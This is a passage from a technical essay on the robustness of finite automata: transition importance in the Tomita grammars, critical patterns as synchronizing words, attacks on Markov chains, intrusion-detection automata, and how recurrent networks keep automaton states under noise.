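| 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum is −3, and the count does fall from 24 to 21. The lost strings are babba, ababb and baabb.

The formula counts prefixes in the altered machine and completions in the original. Counting both in the original gives −2 instead of −3, because it misses baabb, which uses the redirected transition twice. This error grows with length, and at length 40 the computed loss exceeds the number of strings of that length in Tomita-4. Counting prefixes in the original machine and completions in the altered one also gives the correct −3.

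The same decomposition is standard in the theory of random processes. *Perturbations of Markov Chains* (2024) writes the difference between two chains after n steps as a sum. In each term, the altered chain runs first, the changed step comes next and the original chain finishes. *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance* (2015) bounds each term separately, using how fast the effect of an earlier position fades in the original chain. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). The lemma compares two policies, or rules for choosing actions. It takes differences in expected future reward under one policy and weights them by how often the other policy visits each state.

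The next table separates the two factors. Its first three rows have the same difference in futures, so only the visits vary.

| Substitution | Prefixes at the source, for prefix lengths 0 to 4 | Completions gained at the new target | Change at length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a→2 | 1, 0, 2, 2, 4 | −2, −1, −1, 0, 0 | −4 |
| 2a→2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | −2, −1, −1, 0, 0 | −3 |
| 3a→2 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 | −2, −1, −1, 0, 0 | −1 |
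| 2a→3 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 3 | −6, −3, −2, −1, 0 | −6 |

The substitution 2a→3 does twice the damage of 2a→2 with fewer visits, because state 3 is closer to rejection than state 2. Timing also matters. With 1a→2, the altered machine visits the source state for only 9 prefixes, compared with 11 for 2a→2, but one of those visits comes at the start, with four symbols left after the redirected one. A transition therefore matters when strings use it often and early enough for the error to affect the result, and when its old and new targets accept different continuations.

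### When gains and losses cancel

In Tomita-4, redirecting a transition changes the number of accepted strings by the number of strings whose label changes. This is because every completion accepted from state 3 is also accepted from state 2, and every completion accepted from state 2 is also accepted from state 1, so a redirect either only adds accepted strings or only removes them.

Tomita-5 has no such order, so redirecting its start state's a-transition to the state that b leads to can leave every count unchanged and still give an IoU of only 1/3. The two targets have equally many accepted completions of every length by symmetry, so every term of the formula is zero, but they share no accepted completion.

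To adapt the formula to sets, we count the completions that the original machine accepts from exactly one of the two targets, instead of subtracting the two numbers of completions. The sum is then an upper bound on the number of strings that change their label. It can exceed the true number because a string can take the wrong transition twice and still get the right label. For the Tomita-5 substitution at length 4, the bound is 12 and the true number is 8. For every substitution on Tomita-4, the bound counts each use of the wrong transition that makes a difference, and for 2a→2 at length 5 it is 3, which is exactly the number of lost strings.

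### Critical states

A critical state is a state whose outgoing transitions carry large importance. This leaves open how to combine the transitions into one score. An attacker who can make one change will choose the worst, while a random fault is better described by the average. For Tomita-4 the two scores disagree:

| State | IoU up to length 20 after each allowed substitution | Lowest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
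| 1 | 0.50, 0.09, 0.23, 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.46, 0.24, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.73, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

State 1 is the most critical by either score, but states 2 and 3 change places.

A critical state need not lie on every accepting path. State 3 is critical, although strings such as aaaa never visit it. Nor is a state critical just because every accepting path crosses it. One example is the start state of a machine that ignores the first symbol and applies Tomita-4 to the rest. Every non-empty accepted string crosses this state, but only once. Redirecting one of its transitions to state 3 removes about 23% of the long accepted strings, and this share does not grow with length. No change at the start state does more damage without using the absorbing state. A change at a state that strings visit repeatedly, such as 3a→3 in Tomita-4, can do more damage than a change at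 a state that every string visits once.

How often a state is visited is also a poor guide, by itself, to how critical it is. *Deep Packet Inspection in FPGAs via Approximate Nondeterministic Automata* (Češka, Havlena and colleagues, 2019) shrinks the automata that scan network packets for signs of an attack. These automata are nondeterministic, so a state may have several next states for the same symbol. In ordinary traffic, packets that begin in a certain way almost always continue with one fixed sequence. The states that check this sequence may be visited often, but merging them into a single state that accepts the same symbols in any order causes few errors, because packets rarely contain a different sequence at that point. Merging was not effective by itself, but on one large set of rules, merging and then removing rarely visited states worked better than removal alone when the target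 was below 30% of the original size.

State 4 of Tomita-4 is absorbing, so the label is fixed once the automaton enters it, which happens when the automaton reads b in state 3. State 4 would be highly critical without Zhang and colleagues' rule against changing absorbing states. Most long strings reach it, and it has no accepted completions while state 1 has many, so both factors in the formula are large. With the engineer's mistake 4a→1, the IoU is only 0.27 for strings up to length 20.

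### Attackers on Markov chains

Oakley and colleagues ask the same question about Markov chains. Their attacker controls either a set of states, with all their outgoing transitions, or a set of individual transitions. Combined with their distinction between attackers who must preserve the chain's structure and attackers who may create transitions, this gives four threat models.

The budget ε limits how much each entry of the transition matrix can change. An attacker with ε = 0.1 who controls five states can therefore change every entry in those five rows by up to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues instead allow only one substitution in the whole machine. Oakley and colleagues mention a shared budget for Markov chains as an extension but do not test it.

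The numerical search for the worst attack minimizes the probability of the desired outcome under linear constraints. This objective is linear if the outcome concerns only the next step, quadratic for two steps, and non-convex in general, so it may have several local minima. The solver, sequential least squares programming, improves a candidate attack iteratively and can stop at a local minimum that isn't the global one. The reported damage is therefore safest to read as a lower bound on what an attacker could do.

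One of their tests shows the effect of visits. A computer joining a network picks a random address and waits ten time steps for a warning that the address is taken. An attacker who suppresses warnings in the first five steps does more harm than one who suppresses them in the last five. This fits the formula, because the newcomer reaches the later steps only if no warning has arrived earlier.

The most direct study of critical states, by Oakley and colleagues, uses a 3 by 3 grid. A robot starts in one corner and should reach the opposite corner within six steps without entering a hazard. Its moves are partly random. The researchers let the attacker target one square at a time, with ε = 0.1 or 0.2, and compare how far the probability of success falls for each square.

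| Controlled square | Attacker may only adjust moves | Attacker may also create moves |
|---|---|---|
| Squares with moves to a hazard or the goal | matter most | matter |
| Centre | matters | matters |
| Start | matters little | matters |
| Hazards and goal themselves | no effect | no effect |

The formula explains this pattern. An attacker who controls one square does the most damage by shifting probability from the next square with the best prospects to the one with the worst. The damage depends on how often the robot visits the controlled square and how much those prospects differ. They differ widely next to a hazard or the goal. The robot always visits the start, but the squares it can normally reach from there have similar prospects. If the attacker is allowed to create moves, the robot can go straight from the start into a hazard.

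A square next to the goal is not necessarily critical. One such square has a single move, which leads to the goal with probability 1, so an attacker who must preserve the structure cannot change anything there. The same would be true of every state in a DFA if we treated its matrices A_a and A_b separately, since each row has a single 1. Damaging a DFA therefore always requires an attacker who can create transitions for a given symbol.

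Attacking a hazard or the goal has no effect because the outcome is decided as soon as the robot arrives there. A DFA decides only at the end of the string, so an absorbing state fixes the label only while its own transitions remain intact. This is why 4a→1 does so much damage in Tomita-4.

On a larger grid of 25 squares, one attacker controlled five squares and could create moves. With ε = 0.3, this attacker reduced the chance of reaching the goal from above 95% to nearly 0. Another attacker, who controlled three squares and could only adjust existing moves, reduced it to 85%. The attackers differed in both the number of squares they controlled and whether they could create moves, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from creating moves.

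### Which inputs count

The IoU weights every string equally. With a maximum length of 20, about half of the strings have exactly 20 symbols, and a and b are equally common at each length. Real inputs are rarely distributed this way. In a log file, for example, b might stand for a failed login and be much rarer than a.

The formula still holds if we replace numbers of strings with probabilities. When the symbols are independent, each term is the probability that the altered machine is in the source state, times the probability of the redirected symbol, times the difference between the probabilities of acceptance from the two targets. The next table shows how often two substitutions on Tomita-4 mislabel a random string of length 10.

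| Probability of b | Mislabelled after 1a→2 | Mislabelled after 3a→3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8% | 26.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 1.9% |

The order of the two transitions reverses when b is rare. With 3a→3, the machine stays in state 3 after bb, however many a's follow, and rejects at the next b. This requires three b's in total, and the string often ends before the third. With 1a→2, the machine sometimes treats an a as a b, so two b's in a row can be enough for a false rejection. A ranking of transitions therefore depends on the input distribution as well as on the length limit.

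*Approximate Reduction of Finite Automata for High-Speed Network Intrusion Detection (Technical Report)* (Češka, Havlena and colleagues, 2017) builds this dependence into its measure of error. It defines the distance between two automata as the probability that exactly one of them accepts a packet, with probabilities taken from a separate automaton that models the traffic. To decide which states to simplify, Češka and colleagues label each state with an estimate of the error. One of their methods accepts every continuation once a packet reaches the chosen state. The most precise label for this method is the probability that a packet reaches the state and would otherwise have been rejected. Like the formula for transitions, this label depends on both how often packets reach the state and how the change affects what follows.

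Their traffic model had 52 states. They modeled the structure of HTTP, the protocol for web pages, by hand and estimated the probabilities from 34,191 packets. They then compared the predicted errors of the simplified automata with the errors on 242,468 real packets.

| Rules for | Target size | Error under the traffic model | Error on real packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| malicious traffic | 40% | 0.0032 | 0.0008 |
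| attacks | 20% | 0.834 | 0.231 |
| backdoors | 20% | at most 0.0012 | 0.063 |
| backdoors | 30% | at most 0.000000034 | 0.0003 |

In the last row, the real error is almost 10,000 times the proven bound. The proof is sound, but it applies only to traffic that follows the model. The discrepancy came from about 70 packets whose probability the model got wrong. A state that looks unimportant under a good traffic model can therefore matter for a small group of real inputs.

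The 2019 method drops the model and labels each state with the number of packets that reach it in a sample of about a million. Češka and colleagues compared this with a method that ignores traffic and removes the states farthest from the start. On a set of rules for recognising network protocols, the method without traffic data produced no useful approximation, while removing the least visited states halved the automaton's size and left the share of accepted packets almost unchanged. On rules for detecting spyware, however, the method without traffic data was more precise at some sizes.

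A sample of ordinary traffic is suitable for predicting the damage from an accidental fault, but it can badly understate the damage if someone also chooses the inputs. Even if b is rare in the log file, an attacker who knows about the change 3a→3 only needs to submit the string bbab, which the original machine accepts and the altered one rejects.

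## Critical patterns: substrings that settle the classification

Any string that contains bbb is outside Tomita-4, so that substring alone is enough to determine the label. Zhang and colleagues call such a substring a critical pattern and treat it as a signature of the DFA, a coarser one than transition importance. Unlike a transition, a pattern is visible in the input. It is also useful in robustness tests, because a tester who leaves bbb in place can change every other symbol without changing the true label.

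### Absolute, relative and perfect patterns

Take a candidate substring m and sort a set of strings into four cells:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Contains m | P₊ | N₊ |
| Does not contain m | P₋ | N₋ |

Zhang and colleagues define two scores from these counts:

absolute score = |P₊ − N₊| / (P₊ + N₊);

relative score = |P₊/(P₊ + P₋) − N₊/(N₊ + N₋)|.

The absolute score uses only the top row and measures how reliably we can guess the label once we have seen m. The relative score uses all four cells and measures how much more common m is in one class than in the other. Among substrings of length k, the absolute pattern has the highest absolute score and the relative pattern has the highest relative score.

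The two can differ, as the 32 strings of length 5 show for Tomita-4:

| Substring | P₊ | N₊ | P₋ | N₋ | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 17 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| bb | 11 | 8 | 13 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| bbb | 0 | 8 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Among substrings of two symbols, aa has the highest absolute score because a short string with two a's in a row has little room for bbb. The relative pattern is bb, which occurs in every rejected string. Among substrings of three symbols, the relative pattern is bbb. In strings of length 5, aaa and aba tie with it on the absolute score because they leave no room for bbb. In longer strings, only bbb keeps an absolute score of 1.

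A perfect absolute pattern is the shortest substring with an absolute score of exactly 1 over strings of all lengths. It does not have to occur in every rejected string. In Tomita-7, for example, abab is a perfect absolute pattern, but the machine also rejects aabbaabb, which doesn't contain it, so the relative score of abab is below 1.

Scores below 1 depend heavily on string length, whereas a perfect pattern has the same score at every length where it occurs. Tomita-4 rejects almost all long strings, so it also rejects almost all long strings that contain any given substring. At length 200, even the single symbol a has an absolute score above 0.999999, although it does nothing to cause a rejection.

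### Perfect patterns and synchronizing words

A synchronizing word, also called a reset word, is a string that leaves a DFA in the same state no matter which state it starts in. For a minimal DFA with a single absorbing state, the perfect patterns are exactly the shortest synchronizing words.

To see why, suppose that every string containing m is rejected. The machine can be in any state when m begins, because some prefix leads to each state. From each of these states, m must lead to a state with no accepted continuation. A minimal DFA has only one such state, and it is absorbing, so m leads there from every state. Conversely, a synchronizing word must end in the absorbing state, since the machine stays there if it starts there, so every string containing that word is rejected. The same argument applies to an accepting absorbing state, with the labels exchanged.

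Tomita-5 has no perfect pattern because it has no absorbing state, so no substring can settle the label. It also has no synchronizing word, because each symbol permutes its four states and the same input therefore always takes two different states to two different states. The same is true of Tomita-6.

A string that synchronizes the machine is a critical pattern only if the state it leads to is absorbing. A two-state machine for "the string ends in b" is synchronized by the single symbol b, which leads to the accepting state from either state. But a later a can change the label, so b is not a critical pattern. A machine with both an accepting and a rejecting absorbing state has no perfect pattern either, because the symbols before the pattern may already have settled the label either way.

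### The search algorithm

Zhang and colleagues search for patterns one length at a time:

1. For each state, list all words of length k that lead from it to the absorbing state.
2. Choose the word that occurs in the most lists.
3. Divide the number of lists that contain it by the number of states n. This share is the word's confidence.

A confidence of 1 means that the word is synchronizing. For Tomita-4 and k = 2, the lists are as follows.

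| Starting state | Words of length 2 that lead to state 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | bb |
| 3 | ba, bb |
| 4 | aa, ab, ba, bb |

The word bb occurs in three of the four lists, so its confidence is 3/4. Zhang and colleagues print 2/3, which is the value without the absorbing state. But their figures for Tomita-7, 3/5 for ab and 4/5 for bab, include that state. Without it, they would be 1/2 and 3/4. The printed confidences for the two machines are therefore not comparable.

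The algorithm found a perfect pattern for each of the five machines they tested:

| Machine | States | Pattern | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita-4 | 4 | bbb | 3 |
| Tomita-7 | 5 | abab | 4 |
| DFA 3 | 6 | bbaabb | 6 |
| DFA 4 | 7 | bbaaaabb | 8 |
| DFA 5 | 8 | aaaa | 4 |

The last three machines were randomly generated. The machine with eight states has a shorter pattern than the one with seven, so more states do not necessarily mean a longer pattern. The entry for DFA 3 must contain a misprint, because with the transitions given in the paper, bbaabb leads from state 1 to state 3, not to the absorbing state. The shorter word bbabb reaches the absorbing state from every state.

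Zhang and colleagues observe that the confidence never falls as k grows. This is true of every DFA with an absorbing state. If we append any symbol to the best word of length k, every run that has reached the absorbing state stays there, so the longer word covers at least as many states.

They propose the confidence as a substitute for the absolute score, which is harder to compute. As evidence, they generated 1,000 strings of fewer than 15 symbols for each Tomita-7 pattern. The absolute scores were 0.674 for ab, 0.912 for bab and 1 for abab, in the same order as the confidences. If all strings of 1 to 14 symbols are equally likely, the exact values for ab and bab are 0.889 and 0.971, so the sample probably contained a larger share of short strings. The order is the same either way, but three patterns from one machine are weak evidence for a general relationship. The confidence also weights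 all states equally, even though strings visit some states far more often than others.

### How long a pattern can be

A DFA with n states and one absorbing state that every other state can reach always has a synchronizing word, and the shortest one has at most n(n − 1)/2 symbols. To prove this, we place a token on every state except the absorbing one. Each symbol moves all tokens along its transitions. Tokens that meet merge, and tokens that reach the absorbing state disappear.

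Suppose r tokens are left. We pick the token closest to the absorbing state and read the symbols along its shortest path. No other token lies on that path, because it would be closer. The path's intermediate states are therefore among the n − 1 − r states without a token, and the path has at most n − r steps. At the end of it, at least one token has disappeared. The number of tokens starts at n − 1, so the total is at most

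1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2.

Zhang and colleagues sketch a proof that uses the same sum. Their proof assumes that the remaining states still lie at the right distances after each step, but reading a word moves all of them. Counting the states without a token fills this gap.

The proof also gives a fast way to construct a pattern, though the pattern is not always the shortest. For Tomita-7, this method produces b, then ab, then ab again. The result, babab, is one symbol longer than abab.

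Researchers on synchronizing automata already knew this bound, which Volkov (2025) credits to Igor Rystsov in *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds*. In that literature, an absorbing state is called a zero or a sink. Finding the corresponding bound for machines without an absorbing state is much harder. Jan Černý constructed machines that need (n − 1)² symbols, and the Černý conjecture is that no synchronizing machine needs more. The conjecture was still open when Szykuła (2026) surveyed the field in *Synchronizing Automata*, and the best proven upper bound grows like 0.1654n³.

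### Why the size of the alphabet matters

Rystsov also found machines that reach n(n − 1)/2 exactly. Each has n states, numbered from 0 to n − 1, with 0 as the absorbing state, and n − 1 symbols. The first symbol moves state 1 to state 0 and leaves the others in place. Each of the other symbols swaps two neighbouring states, such as 1 and 2, or 2 and 3. At the start every state has a token, so the numbers of the states with tokens add up to n(n − 1)/2. A symbol can lower this sum by at most 1, because swapping two tokens leaves it unchanged and moving a single token down lowers it by 1. The sum has to reach 0, so every synchronizing word is at least n(n − 1)/2 symbols long. Ananichev (2017), in *A new lower bound for reset threshold of synchronizing automata*, suspects that these machines were known before Rystsov but could not trace their origin.

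For n = 5, Rystsov's machine has a four-symbol alphabet and needs a word of length 10. This contradicts a theorem of Zhang and colleagues, who state that the pattern of a five-state DFA has length at most 9. They omit the proof and set no limit on the alphabet. The counterexample can also meet their requirement that the DFA be minimal. If states 1 to 4 accept and state 0 rejects, the length of the shortest rejected continuation is different for each state, so no two states can be merged.

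Their examples all use two symbols, and for two symbols the theorem is correct. A machine that needs 10 symbols would have to use the maximum number of steps at every stage of the token argument. Its states would have to lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the absorbing state. One symbol would have to empty state 1 and permute the other three, and the other symbol would have to permute all four. Checking the possible permutations leaves only one candidate, apart from exchanging a and b:

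| State | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (absorbing) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among the machines considered here with five states and two symbols, the shortest synchronizing word has at most nine symbols, and one machine reaches this maximum with ababbabba. For three and four states, Zhang and colleagues found two-symbol machines that reach the general bound, with the patterns bab and babaab respectively.

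They conjecture that a tighter bound exists that depends on the alphabet size as well as the number of states. Rystsov's machines show that the general bound cannot be improved once the alphabet has n − 1 symbols. For two symbols, the exact maximum is unknown for large n, but several researchers have constructed machines with long synchronizing words:

- Pribavkina (2009), in *Slowly Synchronizing Automata with Zero and Incomplete Sets*, reached n²/4 + n/2 − 1.
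- Pavel Martyugin reached (n² + 6n − 16)/4, rounded up, for every n from 8.
- Ananichev, using an idea from Vojtěch Vorel's thesis, reached n²/4 + 2n − 9 for n = 16, 28, 40 and so on in steps of 12.

| States | Pribavkina | Martyugin | Ananichev and Vorel | General upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 71 | 84 | 87 | 120 |
| 28 | 209 | 234 | 243 | 378 |
| 100 | 2,549 | 2,646 | 2,691 | 4,950 |

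The n²/4 comes from Vorel's idea of attaching a long tail of states to a small machine, with the absorbing state at the end of the tail. One symbol moves a token one step down the tail, and the other returns it from anywhere on the tail to the small machine. Each token therefore needs its own uninterrupted run down the tail. If the tail and the small machine each have about n/2 states, this takes about n/2 runs of n/2 symbols, or about n²/4 symbols in total. In September 2025, Volkov still listed n²/4 + 2n − 9 as the best for two symbols. Ananichev is sure it is not the true maximum, because computer experiments found component machines that need even longer words.

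### Finding the shortest pattern

Deciding whether a synchronizing word exists is easy. If the automaton has an absorbing state, one only has to check that every other state can reach it. Otherwise, the best known method, according to Szykuła, takes time proportional to the alphabet size times n².

Finding the shortest synchronizing word is NP-hard, even when the DFA has only two symbols and an absorbing state. One can show this by turning a logical formula into a DFA. The formula has v variables and consists of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂", that must all be true.

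1. For each clause, build a chain of v + 1 states.
2. In the j-th state of a chain, let the symbol a mean that variable j is true and b that it is false.
3. If this value makes the clause true, go to the absorbing state. Otherwise, go to the next state in the chain.
4. From the last state of every chain, go to the absorbing state on either symbol.

Every word of v + 1 symbols synchronizes this machine. A word of v symbols does so exactly when it describes an assignment that makes every clause true. A fast method for finding the shortest synchronizing word would therefore decide whether any such formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

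Listing words, as Zhang and colleagues do, becomes infeasible long before this worst case is reached. For the 16-state machine in the table above, the search would have to reach length 87, where there are about 10²⁶ words. Tracking the set of states that still have tokens takes much less computation, because only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 such sets exist for 16 states. A breadth-first search through these sets finds the shortest word, although the number of sets doubles with each additional state.

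More refined exact methods can handle much larger machines in typical cases. *An Improved Algorithm for Finding the Shortest Synchronizing Words* (2022) reports an average time of 9 minutes and 42 seconds in parallel mode for random two-symbol machines with 500 states. The average length of the shortest synchronizing word followed 2.284·n^0.515 for n states, or about 56 symbols for 500 states. Most random machines have no absorbing state, so these figures are only a rough guide to critical patterns, but they suggest that very long ones are rare.

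### When inserted symbols break a pattern

The pattern bbb settles the classification only if its symbols are adjacent. Inserting one a into abbba gives abbaba, which is in Tomita-4. The insertion breaks up the pattern and also changes the true label.

Tomita-7 rejects a string exactly when it contains a, b, a and b in that order, with or without other symbols between them. The machine has four accepting states, one for each block of `b*a*b*a*`, and never returns to an earlier state. An a moves it from state 1 to state 2, a later b to state 3, another a to state 4, and another b to the rejecting state. Symbols in between either leave the state unchanged or advance it further.

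No insertion can therefore turn a rejected Tomita-7 string into an accepted one, so a tester can make unlimited label-preserving edits to rejected strings without querying the oracle. Deletions and substitutions can change the label. For example, removing the last b from the rejected string abab leaves aba, which is in the language.

The same argument works for any n-state machine that has one absorbing state and never returns to a state it has left. Every non-absorbing state must have a symbol that leads out of it, so reading the whole alphabet once moves every token that has not reached the absorbing state forward at least once, even if other symbols are inserted in between. Repeating the alphabet n − 1 times therefore gives a word that settles the label despite insertions, though a shorter word may do the same.

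### Synchronizing against an opponent

*Adversarial Synchronization* (Lipin and Volkov, 2026) studies a related problem as a game. Alice and Bob take turns extending a string, Alice by one symbol and Bob by any finite word, including the empty one. Alice wins if the combined string becomes a synchronizing word, and Bob wins if he can prevent this forever. The stated motive is to regain control of a device in an unknown state while an adversary resists.

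For critical patterns, Bob inserts symbols between the letters of a pattern. Alice can choose each letter after seeing Bob's previous answer, whereas the letters of a scattered pattern are fixed in advance.

If the machine has an absorbing state, we can determine who wins by grouping states that can reach each other into components. Alice wins exactly when every state other than the absorbing one has a symbol that leads out of its component. If some state has no such symbol, Bob can always return a token to it. Lipin and Volkov show that this test takes time proportional to the number of transitions.

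Tomita-4 fails the test. States 1, 2 and 3 can all reach one another, and neither symbol leads out of this component from state 1. Bob can keep the run inside it by answering every b with an a. The results for all seven grammars are as follows.

| Grammar | States | Shortest perfect pattern | Still settles the label when scattered | Alice wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | b | yes | yes |
| 2 | 3 | aa or bb | no | yes |
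| 3 | 5 | baba | no | no |
| 4 | 4 | bbb | no | no |
| 5 and 6 | 4 and 3 | none | – | no |
| 7 | 5 | abab | yes | yes |

On Tomita-2, the repetitions of ab, Alice needs to adapt to Bob's moves. No fixed word works against insertions, because a long enough repetition of ab contains every word as a subsequence and is still accepted. But after Alice's first a, only the token on state 2 is left, and she can remove it by playing a if Bob leaves it there or b if he moves it back to state 1. Lipin and Volkov use the same three-state machine, without mentioning the Tomita grammars, to show that their result covers machines that earlier algebraic methods did not.

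Their main theorem is that if Alice can always win, she needs fewer than n moves, where n is the number of states. If Bob answers every move with the empty word, her symbols form a synchronizing word shorter than n. The theorem also covers machines without an absorbing state, but the proof is short for machines that have one. We order the components so that transitions between them only lead forward, and Alice clears them in this order. The first component has at most as many tokens as states. Each of her moves takes at least one token out of it, and none can come back. She then clears the next component in the same way. In total she needs at most one move for each state other than the absorbing one, which is n − 1 moves.

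Tomita-7 reaches this limit with five states and a four-symbol pattern. A pattern longer than the limit guarantees that Bob wins. The shortest pattern for the seven-state machine in Zhang and colleagues' experiments has eight symbols, so Bob can prevent synchronization on it. Bob can also win when the pattern is shorter, as he does on Tomita-3 and Tomita-4, whose patterns have fewer symbols than the machines have states.

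The theorem also depends on Bob being able to answer with words of any length. If his answers must have fewer than k symbols, Alice can win on some machines whose shortest synchronizing word has at least n(n − 1)/(2k) symbols. For k = 1, he can only pass, and these are Rystsov's machines. For k = 2, he can insert at most one symbol at a time, and the shortest synchronizing word for the five-state machine in this series has six symbols, two more than the theorem would allow if his answers were unlimited.

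## When a trained network keeps the states of an automaton under noise

A recurrent network that implements a DFA represents each state as a region of hidden vectors, and it follows the DFA as long as its hidden vector stays in the right region. Rounding errors, electronic noise and small changes to the weights all move the vector slightly. How much harm this does depends on whether later updates shrink the error or let it grow.

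### How an update corrects an error

Suppose a network has one neuron per state, with a value near 1 for the current state and near 0 for the others. In a network for Tomita-4, the neuron for state 4 must remember that bbb has occurred. While the network reads a's, this neuron's value x can follow the rule

x_next = σ(H·x − H/2), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

H sets the strength of the weights. A fixed point is a value that the rule leaves unchanged. If H is 4 or less, the only fixed point is ½, and every starting value drifts towards it. If H is above 4, there are three fixed points. The lowest and highest attract nearby values, and the middle one, ½, repels them.

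| Number of a's read | H = 3, start at 1 | H = 8, start at 1 | H = 8, start at 0.70 | H = 8, start at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

With H = 3, the memory of bbb fades even without noise. With H = 8, if noise lowers a neuron's value from the high fixed point to 0.70, the value recovers within a few symbols, because each symbol multiplies a small error near that fixed point by about 0.17. The value also stays high if noise shifts it by up to 0.13 in the same direction at every symbol, however long the string is. But if an error takes the value below ½, later symbols move it towards the low fixed point, and the network changes state.

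### Building an automaton into a network

This rule comes from Omlin and Giles (1996), *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They had observed that networks trained to behave like DFAs get worse on long strings, which they attributed to unstable internal states, so they set the weights by hand instead of training them.

The construction implements a DFA with n states in a second-order RNN with n + 1 neurons. Each state has its own neuron, and the extra neuron indicates whether the string is accepted.

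- If a symbol takes state j to state i, the weight from neuron j to neuron i for that symbol is H.
- If a symbol takes state j to a different state, the weight from neuron j to itself for that symbol is −H, which switches the neuron off.
- The weight from neuron j to the answer neuron is H if the next state accepts and −H if it rejects.
- Every neuron has a bias of −H/2, and all other weights are 0.

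For Tomita-4 with H = 3, the network correctly rejects bbb and bbbaaaa but wrongly accepts bbbaaaaa. By the fifth a, the neuron for state 4 has fallen to about 0.57, and the neuron for state 1, which should be off, has risen to about 0.86. This error occurs without any outside disturbance, because the small signals from neurons that should be off are enough to cause it.

The proof of stability is about these leaked signals. In the worst case, a neuron that should stay off receives them from D neurons at once, where D is the largest number of states that any one symbol sends to the same state. Its value then follows

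x_next = σ(H·D·x − H/2).

The low fixed point exists only if H is large enough for the given D. The threshold is the H at which the curve just touches the line x_next = x, and it can be calculated from that condition:

| D | Smallest H with a stable low value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 |

A neuron that is on must also stay on despite the leaks. Omlin and Giles prove that the network accepts exactly the DFA's language, for strings of every length, if H is above the thresholds for both low and high signals and the high fixed point exceeds

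½ · (1 + 1/n + 2u/H),

where u is the unstable fixed point for high signals. In Tomita-4, the symbol a sends three states to state 1, so D = 3. With H just above 8.4, the high fixed point is about 0.98 and the bound is about 0.69, so the guarantee holds.

These conditions are sufficient but usually much stricter than necessary. Omlin and Giles encoded a random 100-state DFA and tested it on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000, raising H in steps of 0.1. Performance improved sharply between H = 5 and H = 6, and there were no errors above 6.3. If all 100 states could leak into one neuron, the worst-case formula would require H = 16.9. The test suggests that typical machines are far from the worst case, though it does not prove that 6.3 is enough for every string.

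A companion paper, *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996), reports that the necessary strength was almost constant for random DFAs with 10, 100 and 1,000 states. For some extreme DFAs, it grew with the number of states. According to the first paper, one symbol in these DFAs sends many states to the same state. A machine that checks a format may well have this structure, since every violation can lead to the same absorbing state.

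### Noise with a limit

Omlin and Giles show that a network can keep the states of any DFA. In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (1996), Casey studied whether, conversely, a network that tolerates noise has to keep them. He concluded that if the noise has a fixed limit and the network must never make a mistake, the network's state space must mirror the minimal DFA.

Two prefixes that lead to different states of the minimal DFA have some continuation that gives them different labels. In Tomita-4, for example, b and bb lead to different states, and appending b to each gives bb, which is in the language, and bbb, which is not. If some permitted noise could lead the network to the same hidden vector after either prefix, the network would give both extended strings the same answer, and one answer would be wrong. The sets of hidden vectors that the two prefixes can reach must therefore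 be disjoint for the network to classify every string correctly under the noise.

Several separate regions may represent the same DFA state, just as a non-minimal DFA can have several equivalent states. However, no region may represent more than one state of the minimal DFA.

The argument also suggests that the number of regions is finite because noise spreads each region over a minimum volume, and only finitely many such volumes fit in a bounded space. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, prove more generally that even an arbitrarily small amount of analog noise reduces discrete-time analog systems to the power of finite automata. They also show that networks can still recognise every regular language if the noise stays below a small enough limit.

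### Noise without a limit

Gaussian noise can take arbitrarily large values, though rarely. If the noise on the neuron for state 4 has a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that a single disturbance moves the neuron from 0.98 to below ½ is about one in 1.2 million per symbol. On a long enough string this will almost certainly happen, and the network then has no record that bbb occurred.

Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, determine exactly which languages survive. They say that a network recognises a language with reliability ε if it accepts every string in the language with probability at least ½ + ε and every other string with probability at most ½ − ε. Under Gaussian noise, some network can do this if and only if the language consists of

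- finitely many individual strings, and
- all strings that end in one of finitely many given endings.

The last few symbols must therefore determine the label, with only finitely many exceptions. This allows the rule "ends in b" but excludes "begins with a", whatever network size, weights and noise parameters the designer chooses.

The proof of the negative part has four steps.

1. Whatever the current hidden vector is, the noise can carry the network into one fixed part of the space. A share c of the probability distribution of the next vector is therefore the same for all current vectors.
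2. If we start the network from two different distributions and give it the same symbols, each symbol multiplies the difference between the distributions by at most 1 − c.
3. After r symbols, the two probabilities of acceptance differ by at most (1 − c)ʳ.
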